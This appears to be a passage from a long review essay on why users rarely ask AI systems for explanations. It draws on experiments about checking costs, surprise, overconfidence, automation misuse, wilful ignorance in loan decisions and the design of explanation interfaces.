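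Wrong estimates can come from how a company describes its product. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models when people should confirm the steps of an AI agent carrying out long tasks. It notes that people's willingness to check depends on how reliable they believe the agent to be, as well as on its actual accuracy. Optimistic publicity about benchmark scores can therefore lead them to check less or stop altogether. Beretta and Rinzivillo describe the resulting attitude as "It usually gets things right, so why bother?" This reasoning applies the rule correctly when the system really is reliable and little is at stake, but it leaves errors in place when the system is less reliable.

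Knowing the average error rate isn't enough either, because users would save the most effort by asking only about the outputs that are likely to be wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who saw a language model's answers with no display of uncertainty did not check wrong answers significantly more than right ones. With one type of uncertainty display, participants clicked links for about 20% of wrong answers and 12% of right ones. They were checking sources rather than asking for explanations, but in both cases effort spread evenly over right and wrong answers is mostly wasted.

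The maze studies can't show how much wrong estimates matter. During training, participants received feedback on every answer, and two of the AI's ten suggestions were wrong. Participants therefore began the test with good evidence of the AI's true error rate, which few users of a new product have.

Defenders of the view can reply that ordinary use supplies this evidence in time. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, cites earlier experiments in which people revised a stated accuracy after observing a system's actual accuracy. In another experiment, people who had experienced an automated aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard about them. Trattner models the revision with a weighted average:

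estimated reliability = (*κ* × stated reliability + outputs seen to be right) ÷ (*κ* + outputs seen).

The constant *κ* is the number of observed outputs that count as much as the original statement. Suppose a company says its system is right 99% of the time, *κ* is 20, and the true figure is 95%. After 100 outputs, 95 of them right, the user's estimate is (19.8 + 95) ÷ 120, or 95.7%. The believed error rate rises from 1% to 4.3%. Without any training, the smallest loss that makes asking worthwhile falls from 4,000 seconds to about 920, close to the correct threshold of 800.

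The calculation assumes, however, that the user learns whether each output was right. Trattner's model describes practice sessions in which a correct explanation from another source follows every answer. People who skip explanations have to discover errors in some other way, such as when a program fails to run or a recommended restaurant turns out to be closed, and they may never notice a wrong date in a summary.

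If the user in the example notices only one of the five errors, 99 outputs seem right, and the new estimate is (19.8 + 99) ÷ 120, or exactly 99%. The hundred outputs therefore seem to confirm the company's figure, and further use would never correct it if the user kept noticing errors at the same rate.

Opening explanations early on could reveal some of the hidden errors, a benefit that the rule doesn't include. But users would learn slowly because errors are rare. With a 5% error rate and explanations that reveal half of the errors, about 60% of users who opened the first 20 explanations would find nothing wrong. Opening 100 would reduce that to about 8%, but it would take 33 minutes.

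Users may make better use of their time by reading the results of someone else's test of the system than by asking for explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study of clinicians who did not have time for explanations of predictions about individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. A trial on many patients can give clinicians an estimate of the error rate that they could not easily get from their own cases, although they can't use it to identify which patients' predictions are wrong.

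## The view that people do not ask because nothing looks wrong

A user deciding whether an explanation is worth the effort first estimates the chance that the output is wrong. Many users may never make that estimate, because nothing about the output makes them think of errors. Suppose a chatbot gives 1847 as the date of a treaty signed in 1848. Someone who doesn't know the date sees a plausible year and writes it down. A quicker explanation would not help this person, who never considered opening one.

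### From surprise to a request

On this view, users ask for an explanation only after several other steps. They expect a certain kind of output, compare the actual output with that expectation, notice a clash and want to know the reason. The effort of opening an explanation matters only after these steps. If a wrong output fits their expectations, they notice no clash and don't ask. They can also miss an error because they know too little about the subject to expect anything in particular. A correct output can prompt a request if it looks odd. Requests should therefore follow surprising outputs, whether right or wrong, and miss errors that don't surprise the user.

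This account fits Mao's finding that people turned to explanations when the output looked anomalous. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for ordinary users, most participants said they would question an AI prediction that clashed with their own. But some who were confident in their own judgement would lose trust in the AI and not look at its explanation. The rental experiment also showed that surprise doesn't guarantee a request.

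When an AI agrees with people, they may also be less likely to read an explanation that is already on the screen. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, whenever participants overlooked an attention test hidden in an explanation, the AI had agreed with their first choice.

In *When to explain*, Krause and Vossen (2020) argue that an AI agent that waits for questions will often miss when a user needs an explanation. They suggest that people ask because they distrust a decision, are unsure they understood it, don't know the topic or are curious. Krause and Vossen propose that agents also watch for signs of confusion, such as lowered eyebrows, rising intonation or an "um", but offer no data on how well this would work. It would do little for the person with the wrong treaty date, who isn't confused. Krause and Vossen also propose that an agent explain itself when it is uncertain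 or detects that the user believes something different. Those triggers don't depend on the user noticing a problem, but they fail when the agent is confidently wrong and the user agrees with it.

### A robot with a more accurate map

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) counted requests for explanations in a game where they controlled how odd the output looked. Each of 27 players played the commander of a search-and-rescue robot in a damaged building. The player had a map from before the disaster, while the robot's map showed which paths rubble now blocked and which had opened up. On each of 12 maps, the robot proposed a route, and the player judged whether it was the best route or just one that would work. A player who was unsure could pass or request an explanation, which listed differences between the two maps.

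Players earned 50 points for a right judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one. They lost 5 points for each request and none for passing. They received $10 for taking part and a bonus of up to $10 based on their score.

Some of the robot's routes were the best on its own map but looked needlessly long or otherwise strange on the player's map. Others were compromises between the two maps. Players asked for explanations of these two kinds of route about equally often. They asked considerably less often when the route was the best one on their own map, but still about a third of the time.

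The scoring helps explain why players asked so often about routes that looked right. A right judgement was worth 70 points more than a wrong one, so asking was worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right by just over 7 percentage points. The researchers also told players that they would lose 400 points for accepting a route the robot could not follow. That penalty alone made asking worthwhile for anyone who saw more than a 1.25% chance of such a route, provided the explanation exposed the problem. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the remaining requests to this incentive for caution and to the difficulty of finding the best route by eye.

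The game contained no unworkable routes. It shows that a visible mismatch prompts requests, but not that errors do. The results even hint at the opposite, since players asked least about the least efficient routes, which looked best on their outdated maps. On the robot's map, those routes had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the routes that really were best.

The size of these differences is uncertain. The averages may come from different sets of maps, and the paper reports 382 cases of routes that required explanations, although 27 players with 12 maps each could have seen at most 324 routes. The players also seemed to fall into two groups, those who asked often and those who seldom did, so a few players changing groups could have moved the averages noticeably.

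### Why errors can feel right

Users who think they already understand an output see no need for an explanation, but they may be wrong. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people believe they understand how something works better than they do. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that depended on knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

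People rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. They did not notice this until they were asked for an explanation, and a person who accepts a film recommendation never has to explain how the system works.

This result concerns objects like can openers, so applying it to AI systems such as recommendation algorithms takes a further step. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives one reason to think it applies, which is that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who gets good results from a chatbot every day could easily make that mistake. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they know whatever they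 can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that this illusion will grow as access becomes easier.

People who work with a chatbot can also overestimate how many of their answers are right. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), 246 people worked on 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and had to send ChatGPT at least one prompt about each. On average, they answered 13.0 correctly but believed they had answered 16.5 correctly. ChatGPT did seem to help, since people in an earlier study averaged 9.5 without it.

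The participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, averaging 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer from a typical participant, you could use the confidence ratings to pick the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Participants' doubt was therefore a weak guide to which answers needed another look.

They overrated ChatGPT too. On average they guessed that it would have solved 17.7 of the problems alone, an error rate of 11%, but it solved 13.65, an error rate of 32%. The guesses vary so widely that some people must have entered numbers above 20, so the average exaggerates what a typical participant believed.

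Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most participants rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per problem. They often pasted in the question and accepted the answer. Asking "why?" takes a second prompt, so participants can't have asked it about most answers. People with higher AI literacy were more overconfident, which suggests that general knowledge about AI does not make its errors easier to notice.

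*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes a possible cause. People normally start checking their work when it feels difficult, and instant, fluent answers remove much of that feeling, especially for novices. This could also be why Claude's users questioned its reasoning less when it produced a document or program that looked finished.

However, people aren't always overconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-item test and on average did better than they expected. A group without AI underestimated its scores by 0.9 of an item and a group with an ordinary AI assistant by 0.5, but the gap between scores and predictions did not differ significantly between conditions. People's confidence was also a better guide to whether their answers were right than in the law school study. The figure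 comparable to that study's 62% was 70% for the group with the ordinary assistant. People may therefore miss errors much more in some tasks than in others.

Overconfidence does not always make people accept what an AI tells them. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic questions to answer first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right two thirds of the time. When the advice contradicted their first answer, people who overestimated their own scores switched to the AI's answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% for people who judged their scores accurately. Like the confident interviewees in *EUCA*, the people who overestimated their scores noticed the disagreement and seem to have blamed the AI.

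Some of that difference may be an artefact. He and colleagues identified the overestimators from the same six questions on which they compared the groups. Because the AI was more accurate than most participants, anyone who ignored it tended to score lower, which made the same estimate of their own score look more inflated. Ignoring the advice could therefore have put people in the overconfident group, but overconfidence could also have led people to ignore the advice. About half of the participants also saw the phrases that had most influenced the AI's advice, but these explanations did not significantly change how the overestimators used it. Participants saw the phrases without having to ask, so we can't tell from the experiment whether overconfident people would have requested them.

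### Operators who had to click for the evidence

Experiments on industrial control measure checking more directly. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) analysed data from 23 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something failed, an automated aid named the fault and recommended a repair. The readings needed to verify its diagnosis, such as tank levels and gas flows, were hidden until a student clicked on them, and then appeared for 10 seconds.

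The researchers had warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. Even so, over the first nine faults, which the aid diagnosed correctly, the students opened only 60% of the readings they needed. The aid's final diagnosis was wrong, and 74% of the students followed it.

People who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings for the nine earlier faults, compared with 49% among those who missed it. Those who caught it had thus been checking thoroughly when nothing was wrong. This is a problem for any system that relies on surprise to prompt users to check, because the wrong diagnosis looked like the others until someone opened the readings.

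Seeing an aid fail can make people check it later, even when no particular output surprises them, but they seem to become cautious only about the function that failed. During training, half of the students had seen the aid fail to raise the alarm for two faults. When it first missed an alarm in the main session, 18% of these students failed to respond in time, compared with 80% of those who had only received the warning. But the students who had seen the failures did not check the aid's diagnoses any more thoroughly than the others. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarise, wrong diagnoses in training made operators check later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them more watchful for missed alarms.

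Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a newer version of the simulation with 88 students. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Among students who then worked through a long run of correct diagnoses, those who had seen the early error opened 97.4% of the relevant readings and the others opened 92.0%. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of the 44 students who had seen the early error followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

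Trust in the aid returned after about 20 correct diagnoses, but the extra checking continued. If people checked only as much as their current trust seemed to justify, they would have checked less as trust recovered. This result is consistent with the cost view if trust ratings are a poor measure of the error rate people expect, or if checking had become a habit that took little effort.

Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to reject it, but four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the display had shown a much lower one. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

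The hidden readings were raw data rather than explanations, and the students had spent hours learning to interpret them. Most users of a chatbot or a recommender lack comparable training, so they would have more trouble recognising when the evidence conflicts with the output, even if they opened all the evidence.

### Users who know they cannot judge

In September 2026, Anthropic published interviews about how 129 participants in its online courses check Claude's work. Sixty-two named something that made checking difficult. The most common barrier was a lack of expertise in the subject, though the researchers had expected it to be time pressure. Some people without technical backgrounds described building software with Claude even though they couldn't tell good code from bad. One person watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's recommendations.

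Expertise gives people expectations that a wrong output can violate. An experienced programmer may notice that a working program has a design that will cause trouble in a year, while a beginner sees only that it runs. These interviewees, however, knew that they might be missing something, and their difficulty often came after they had decided to check. On a five-point scale, they rated their confidence at 3.9 for knowing when to verify, 3.7 for judging correctness and 3.5 for judging completeness.

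The cost view can also explain this barrier, since an explanation has little value to a person who can't spot an error in it. Time pressure ranked low, which counts against a version of that view in which people are mainly too busy. But the participants had volunteered for a course and then for an unpaid interview, so they probably had more time and interest than most users. About two thirds of those who answered the survey questions used AI daily.

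Just over half of the interviewees described checking Claude's output against something outside the conversation, such as source documents, tests or another person. People who never question Claude in the chat may therefore still be checking its answers.

The interviews also included 18 substantial accounts of errors that people had initially missed. Half of these people said the experience had changed how they work. Some now made Claude quote its source before giving a recommendation, and others approved each step of a long task instead of reviewing only the end. As in the spacecraft experiments, a failure seems to have prompted later checking. But the interviews can't include errors that people still haven't noticed, which matter most to this view.

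### Do people ask more about wrong outputs?

If people ask because something looks wrong, they should ask more often about wrong outputs than right ones, at least when the errors are visible. Very few studies report the two rates separately. The rental experiment gave every participant surprising advice, and every route in the robot game was workable. Tutoring hints are hard to classify as right or wrong.

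The closest comparison is the experiment on source links in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. People clicked the links noticeably more for wrong answers than for right ones when they saw one type of uncertainty display, but not when they saw no display. This fits the idea that people need a trigger and that the errors alone did not provide one, but it is only one experiment.

Explanations that users did not request may also prompt them to ask questions. In the experiments behind *Can You Explain That?* (2019), players tried to identify an image by questioning an AI that could see it. When most of the AI's answers were wrong, players did significantly better if at least a few answers came with correct explanations than if they saw no explanations. To explain this result, the researchers suggest that the explanations helped players recognise doubtful answers, which motivated them to ask clarifying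 questions.

Even a study that reported both rates would not settle the matter alone. Suppose people request an explanation for 50% of outputs that clash with their expectations and 10% of outputs that don't. If 40% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones clash, people will ask about 26% of wrong outputs and 14% of right ones. If only 10% of wrong outputs clash, both rates will be 14%, although surprise affects people exactly as much as before. In general,

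difference between the two rates = (*v* − *f*) × (*a* − *b*),

where *v* and *f* are the shares of wrong and right outputs that clash with expectations, and *a* and *b* are the request rates with and without a clash. Equal rates could mean that surprise has no effect on requests (*a* = *b*) or that errors are no more surprising than correct outputs (*v* = *f*).

Unequal rates would not refute the cost view either. A clash makes the user think an error is more likely, so asking also becomes more worthwhile under the decision rule. The two views differ more clearly about outputs that look right. If users weigh up every output, quicker explanations should increase requests even when nothing seems odd. If users don't think about errors until something surprises them, quicker explanations should mainly increase requests for outputs that clash. Testing this would require recording what users expected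 before they saw each output, then varying how easily they could open an explanation. Mao found that easier access increased requests, but a total can't show whether the extra requests were about outputs that already looked odd.

The confidence ratings from the law school problems allow a rough estimate of how many errors people might catch by asking for explanations. This estimate assumes that people ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level, and that confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width. With the 62% figure from that study, someone who questions 10% of right answers will question roughly 20% of wrong ones. An average participant with 13 right answers and 7 wrong ones would make about 2.7 requests. About half of these would concern wrong answers, a much higher share than if the participant chose at random, but the participant would still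 miss between 5 and 6 of the 7 errors. With the 70% figure from *Designing Against Deskilling*, the same person would question roughly 29% of wrong answers and miss about 5 of the 7.

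## The view that people undervalue or avoid what an explanation would show

*Wilful ignorance* means declining available information because having it would make a preferred choice harder to justify. For example, a loan officer may suspect that a risk score depends partly on a borrower's race and still prefer not to check, even though opening the explanation would take seconds. If race did count, the officer would have to choose between knowingly accepting a biased score and approving a loan that the system predicts will fail.

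People may also skip an explanation because they misjudge what they could do with it, even when they aren't avoiding what it would show. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) tested both ideas in experiments about loans.

### Loans with a bonus for repayment

For the first experiment, Chan recruited 2,512 people online to act as loan officers for a private US lender. According to Recruiting News Network, they reviewed pairs of unemployed applicants who wanted $10,000 for living expenses, and saw each applicant's income, family size, race and gender. An AI put one applicant's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the low-risk applicant, or override it and approve both. The lender would base real loans on some of these decisions.

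According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, one group of participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, and the other received $1.00 if the borrower repaid. The second group therefore had a reason to want accurate predictions and to turn down the risky applicant.

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. The repayment bonus made people more likely to skip the explanation but also more likely to look at the prediction. If the bonus had merely made people hurry, they would probably have skipped both more often.

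Altiorem puts the effect of the repayment bonus on avoidance at 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%. Together, these figures imply that the bonus probably cut the share of participants who looked at the explanation from about 45% to 36%. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports a gap of about 10 points in one condition, which drew attention to the possibility of checking the AI for fairness. The two figures may describe different groups of participants. The difference between them is also small, since chance could move the gap by almost six points in either direction even with 600 people on each kind of pay.

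#### What the explanation could reveal

Chan's explanations used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the facts behind it. For each fact, SHAP averages how much the prediction changes when that fact is added to every possible set of the others. Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk of default with no information about an applicant, 70% with only the applicant's income, 50% with only the applicant's race, and 92% with both. Adding income raises the prediction by 30 points without race and 42 points with it, an average of 36. Adding race raises the prediction by 10 points without income and 22 points with it, an average of 16. The two averages add up to the full 52-point rise. A reader who sees that race added 16 points can no longer assume that the score reflects only the applicant's finances.

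In *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), the plan registered before the experiment, Chan varied both the offer of an explanation and its content. Some participants received a hint that the AI might use financial factors, some a hint that it might use demographic ones, and some no hint. The explanation was a vague description of how the AI worked, an account of the financial factors, or an account of those factors plus race and gender. Other participants always saw an explanation or never did.

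Chan also ran a version in which participants learned whether each applicant's phone number was odd or even, instead of the applicant's race and gender. The gap between the two kinds of pay almost vanished in this version, and it also shrank when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial. In a November 2025 abstract, reproduced in *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026), Chan wrote that the effect "disappeared" in these cases. The 2026 version has the more cautious "faded".

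The effort of asking alone can't easily explain the result of this control, because an explanation about phone numbers takes about as long to read as one about race. The result doesn't show which group's behaviour changed, though. If people with the repayment bonus looked more often once race was gone, they had probably been avoiding the subject. But the gap would also close if people on the fixed bonus looked less often because phone numbers did not interest them. In that case, people with the repayment bonus might have cared less about discrimination rather than been afraid to find it. Telling these possibilities apart requires the viewing rates of both groups in both versions, not just the size of the gap.

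#### Did the avoidance change any decisions?

Learning that race and gender had raised the risk score made people more likely to treat the applicants equally. Altiorem reports an increase of 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%. The increase remained after Chan accounted for how accurate participants expected the AI to be. Participants seem to have objected to how the AI reached its prediction, even if they still believed the prediction.

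These figures allow a rough estimate of how avoidance affected decisions. Among 1,000 people with a repayment bonus, about 88 would skip an explanation that they would have viewed on a fixed bonus. If the explanation would have affected them as much as the average participant, six or seven of the 88 would have treated the applicants equally after reading it. The number could be much higher, up to all 88, if people skipped the explanation because they expected that reading it would lead them to treat the applicants equally.

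Choosing not to know did not protect people from others' disapproval. In a further task, participants could reduce another person's bonus for very little money, one cent per dollar. They took 13.3% of the earnings of people who had a repayment bonus and had accepted a biased recommendation. According to Altiorem, the penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had influenced the score. Avoiding an explanation may therefore work as an excuse only to oneself, or when nobody else can see that an explanation was available.

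### A game with a hidden payoff

Economists studied wilful ignorance long before Chan's experiment, mostly with a game that doesn't involve AI. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), one person chose how to pay themselves and an anonymous partner. Option A paid the chooser $6 and the partner $1, and option B paid each of them $5. When choosers could see all the payments, 74% gave up a dollar and chose B.

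Another group of choosers saw only their own payments. They knew that the partner's payments followed one of two equally likely patterns, and they could click a button to find out which for free.

| Option | Chooser receives | Partner receives if interests conflict | Partner receives if interests align |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 44% of choosers never clicked, and that 86% of those people chose A. Among all choosers whose interests conflicted with their partner's, 37% chose B, half the rate in the first group.

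Not clicking makes the selfish option easier to defend. Without the information, both options give the partner $3 on average, so a chooser can take the extra dollar without appearing to take it from anyone. A chooser who clicks can always give the partner $5, but half the time must give up a dollar to do so. Not clicking avoids that decision, but leaves the partner with $2 less on average than if the chooser had clicked and picked the $5 option.

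Some people may sincerely believe that they owe less to others when they don't know the consequences. Spiekermann suggests that they think the duty to be generous applies only when they are certain of the consequences. A loan officer could likewise accept that it is wrong to use a score known to depend on race, but see nothing wrong with using one that might.

#### Is it the effort of clicking?

The button was free, but pressing it took an extra step and delayed the payment. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, equalized the effort and time by having choosers open one of two folders, marked as revealing or not revealing the partner's payments. Even so, 53% opened the folder that didn't reveal them. Only 27 of the 54 participants were choosers, so the exact percentage is unreliable, but the extra step was evidently not the only reason people avoided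 the information.

*Ignorance by choice*, by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, combined 33,603 decisions from experiments based on this game, with similar results on a larger scale. According to Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, 40% of participants stayed ignorant when they could. When ignorance was possible, 39% made the choice that helped their partner, compared with 55% when it was not.

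#### How much of it is wilful?

*Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (Exley and Kessler, 2021) shows why the original results are not a reliable measure of how many people stay ignorant to protect their image of themselves. In those results, 26% of choosers were selfish when they could see everything, while 44% stayed ignorant, but the 18-point difference can't simply be attributed to image protection. Someone can fail to click out of laziness, inattention or confusion and then be glad of the excuse. A thoroughly selfish person might also stay ignorant to feel better about a choice that the information would not have changed.

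Exley and Kessler, whose studies had a total of 4,626 participants, added a version in which the chooser's payment went to a third person. Everything else stayed the same, but the choosers had nothing to gain and so no selfishness to hide. Between 41% and 55% of them still declined the information, compared with 62% to 72% of people who were choosing for themselves. By this measure, concern for one's image accounts for at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance.

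Much of the rest depended on how the experiment presented the choice. In the usual version, participants could pick A, pick B or ask for the information. In one study, Exley and Kessler changed the payments so that no one's interests conflicted, and 47% of people choosing for themselves and a partner still did not ask. When participants had to say whether they wanted the information before picking an option, the figure fell to 25%. Among participants who received the same information without asking, 92% chose the option that was better for the partner, so few of these people can have been indifferent to their partners.

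The same caution applies to the loan experiment. More than half of the people on a fixed bonus skipped the explanation, although their pay gave them no reason to protect the AI's recommendation. If the other bonus raised the share who skipped from 55% to 64%, it accounts for about one in seven of the skipped explanations in that group. Chan's participants also had to choose whether to see the explanation, while a loan officer at work usually has a button that is easy to ignore, so causes such as inattention probably matter even more there.

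### An unexplained gap in employment

Chan's second experiment left fairness out, so participants had no uncomfortable fact to avoid. They predicted whether a past borrower had repaid a loan, and they earned a bonus if they were right. The AI had labelled the borrower high risk, and the borrower's record showed two years without a job. Participants could pay to see a one-line explanation naming the main factor behind the label.

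Participants stated the most they would pay for this explanation under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, which rewards honest answers. After a participant names a maximum, a price is drawn at random. If the maximum is at least as high as the price, the participant gets the explanation and pays that price. Participants who understate their maximum can't make the explanation cheaper, and they risk missing it at a price they would have paid.

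Participants then received a free private note explaining that the borrower had spent the two years in an accredited training programme. In the data behind the AI's predictions, such gaps usually meant that the person had lost a job, so the AI may have wrongly treated this one as a sign of job loss. After reading the note, participants stated their maximum again.

The note should have made the explanation more valuable, as an invented example shows. Suppose the AI's high-risk labels are right 80% of the time, and the employment gap is the main factor behind half of them. Without the note, a participant will predict default whichever factor the explanation names, so buying it can't improve the prediction. Now suppose the participant gets the note, and a borrower labeled high-risk mainly because of a harmless gap has only a 20% risk of default. Without the explanation, the participant doesn't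 know whether the gap was the main factor, so the risk averages 50% and the participant can only guess. With it, the participant predicts repayment if the gap was the main factor and default otherwise, and is right 80% of the time in either case. If a right answer pays $1, the note raises the explanation's value for the prediction from nothing to 30 cents.

Instead, the most people said they would pay fell by 25.6% after they read the note, so someone who had first offered 20 cents would now offer about 15. It rose (by 23.7%) only when Chan first led participants through the two cases, one in which the gap was the main factor and one in which it was not. Chan calls the mistake a failure of contingent reasoning, meaning that people did not work out what they would do after each possible explanation.

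Participants may have thought that the note had already answered their question, since the note and the explanation can both seem to give "the reason". The note said why the borrower had been out of work, while the explanation would show why the AI had predicted default. But the note is of little use without the explanation. A participant who knows about the training programme but not the basis for the prediction could wrongly dismiss a warning that was based on the borrower's debts.

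The order of the questions may explain part of the fall in offers. In the registered plan, *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), every participant valued the explanation first without the note and then with it. People might offer less the second time because they are bored or less curious. Repetition can't explain why guided participants offered more, since they answered in the same order, but they may have taken the guidance as a hint that a higher offer was the right answer.

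The plan also included a way to separate usefulness from curiosity. Half of the 1,000 planned participants would see the explanation only after making their prediction, when it could no longer improve their chance of a bonus. Anything they offered for it would therefore reflect curiosity or a wish to feel in control.

If this mistake is common, users may ask least when they have the most to contribute. Suppose a program predicts that a patient will develop kidney disease, and the doctor knows that the patient takes a medicine that harmlessly raises one of the test results. An explanation would show whether the prediction depends on that result. A doctor who skips the explanation because she knows the patient is making a mistake, since her knowledge makes the explanation more useful. This may be one reason why experts in Dhaliwal's experiment did not use a larger proportion of the explanations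 than novices did, though nobody has tested whether it is.

### Beyond loans

Both experiments used online participants who made a single kind of decision, with a dollar at stake, about borrowers they would never meet. Professional loan officers answer to employers and to laws against discrimination. This could make them more likely to read an explanation if they fear an audit, or less likely if they fear having to report what it reveals.

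Wilful ignorance also requires that the user gain from following the system, suspect that the explanation would reveal something objectionable, and care enough to be troubled by it. Hiring, lending, insurance and rent pricing can meet these conditions. Film suggestions almost never do, because a viewer who accepts one wrongs nobody, so wilful ignorance can't explain why people leave those explanations unopened.

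People could also fail to combine an explanation with their own knowledge when choosing films. Suppose a service recommends ten cartoons to a viewer who knows that their niece used the account at the weekend. An explanation would show that the recommendations came from that weekend's viewing. The viewer could then work out that they should remove the niece's films from the history, which might improve the suggestions for weeks. A viewer who doesn't make the connection just scrolls past the cartoons.

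## The view that explanations are badly offered

On this view, many users are willing to read explanations, and designers are to blame when they don't. The viewer who scrolls past ten cartoons may not know that the service offers explanations, or may have opened one before and found only "popular with people like you". The button may be hard to see. The explanation may answer a question the user didn't have, be too long, or contain too little to be worth reading.

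A badly placed button also makes explanations harder to request, so this view overlaps with the view that asking takes too much time and effort. However, someone who has never noticed the button hasn't considered how much time and effort pressing it would take. If the problem is how explanations are offered, offering them better should increase requests even when the system, the stakes and the users stay the same.

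### Opening the first page automatically

In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, Bahel, Sriram and Conati tested a better way to offer explanations to people who seemed unlikely to ask for them. They recruited 39 university students to use the tutoring program for constraint problems, all of whom scored low on both need for cognition and conscientiousness (dedication to goals and careful handling of tasks). In the earlier tutoring study, students low in need for cognition had engaged less with explanations, while students low in conscientiousness had learned more with explanations than without them.

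Sixteen students used the original version, which had a "why" button on each hint. The other 23 used a version that automatically opened the first page of the explanation beside the hint, but three of them never received a hint, which left 20 to analyse. The researchers had also tried keeping each hint on the screen for a moment, during which students could only open the explanation. Students in a pilot preferred the automatic page, but it drew their eyes away from the hint, so the researchers made the hint larger and changed its colour.

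Of the 16 students who had to click a button to see the explanation, 7 (44%) opened it and only 3 (19%) went past its first page. Of the 20 who saw the first page already open, 14 (70%) went past it. The fairest comparison is between 19% and 70%, because going past the first page took a deliberate click in both versions. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even in groups this small.

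The new version also included the box with a question for students who closed the explanation within 27 seconds, but it had little effect. Ten students saw the box, and seven closed the explanation anyway. The other three stayed for another 10 to 28 seconds and opened between one and five more pages. Even if all three would have stopped at the first page without the box, 11 of the 20 students would still have read on.

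Of the nine students who had the button but never pressed it, three had not noticed it, four saw no need for an explanation, and two wanted to concentrate on the problem. Only the first three clearly support the view that the offer was at fault. If they had noticed the button, opened the explanation and then read past the first page at the same rate as the other students who opened it, the share of students who got that far would have risen from 19% to about 27%. That is still far below 70%, so poor visibility explains only part of the difference. Bahel and colleagues suggest that an open first page can also show people why an explanation is relevant when they wouldn't have expected it to be.

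Position and labelling probably matter in other products too. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a privacy panel for a chatbot. All participants read the warning at the top and almost all tried the tool for disguising personal details, but only two opened the section labelled "FAQ". The researchers suspect that its position and name were the reasons. The FAQ gave general help rather than reasons for an output, so people might treat a "why?" button differently.

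#### Attention and learning

An eye-tracker showed that students with the automatic page looked at explanations for an average of 34.1 seconds per hint, compared with 6.6 seconds for students with the button. The second figure excludes the two students in the button group who read the most, whom the researchers removed as outliers. Those two spent 171 and 227 seconds per hint on the later pages alone, and including them would raise the group's average to about 31 seconds. The other group's average would also rise if its one outlier were included. Most students with the button read nothing. The automatic page may therefore have spread reading across more students without adding much to the total.

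Learning differed even more. Between tests before and after the session, students with the automatic page made 70% of the possible improvement, and students with the button made 20%. The gap is nearly three standard deviations, which is very large for a change to one window. Students without any explanations had made 45% in the earlier study, so some of the gap may come from an unusually weak button group, although the earlier sample was not restricted to students low in both traits. Students who looked at explanations longer tended to learn more (a correlation of 0.5), but the two who looked longest learned very little. The experiment needs to be repeated before designers count on a gain this large.

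#### Choosing the moment

An explanation can also come at the wrong time. People told Deters and colleagues that they would want help with a faulty spreadsheet formula while still typing it, but help with a password only after several failed attempts. They also named signs a program could use to decide when to offer help, such as a long pause or repeated presses of the same button.

### Answers to a different question

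A "why?" button answers one question, which may not be the one the user has. In *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application*, Lim and Dey (2011) studied Laksa, a phone application that told people whether their friends and colleagues were available. Laksa inferred availability from the person's location, movements, calendar, ringer setting and surrounding sounds, and from who was asking.

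Lim and Dey had found in earlier research that people ask many kinds of questions about such applications, so they gave users a menu. Users could ask why Laksa had reached a conclusion, why it had not reached a different one, when it would reach a given one, and what it would conclude if conditions changed. They could also see the information it had used, the other conclusions it could have reached, and how certain its conclusion was.

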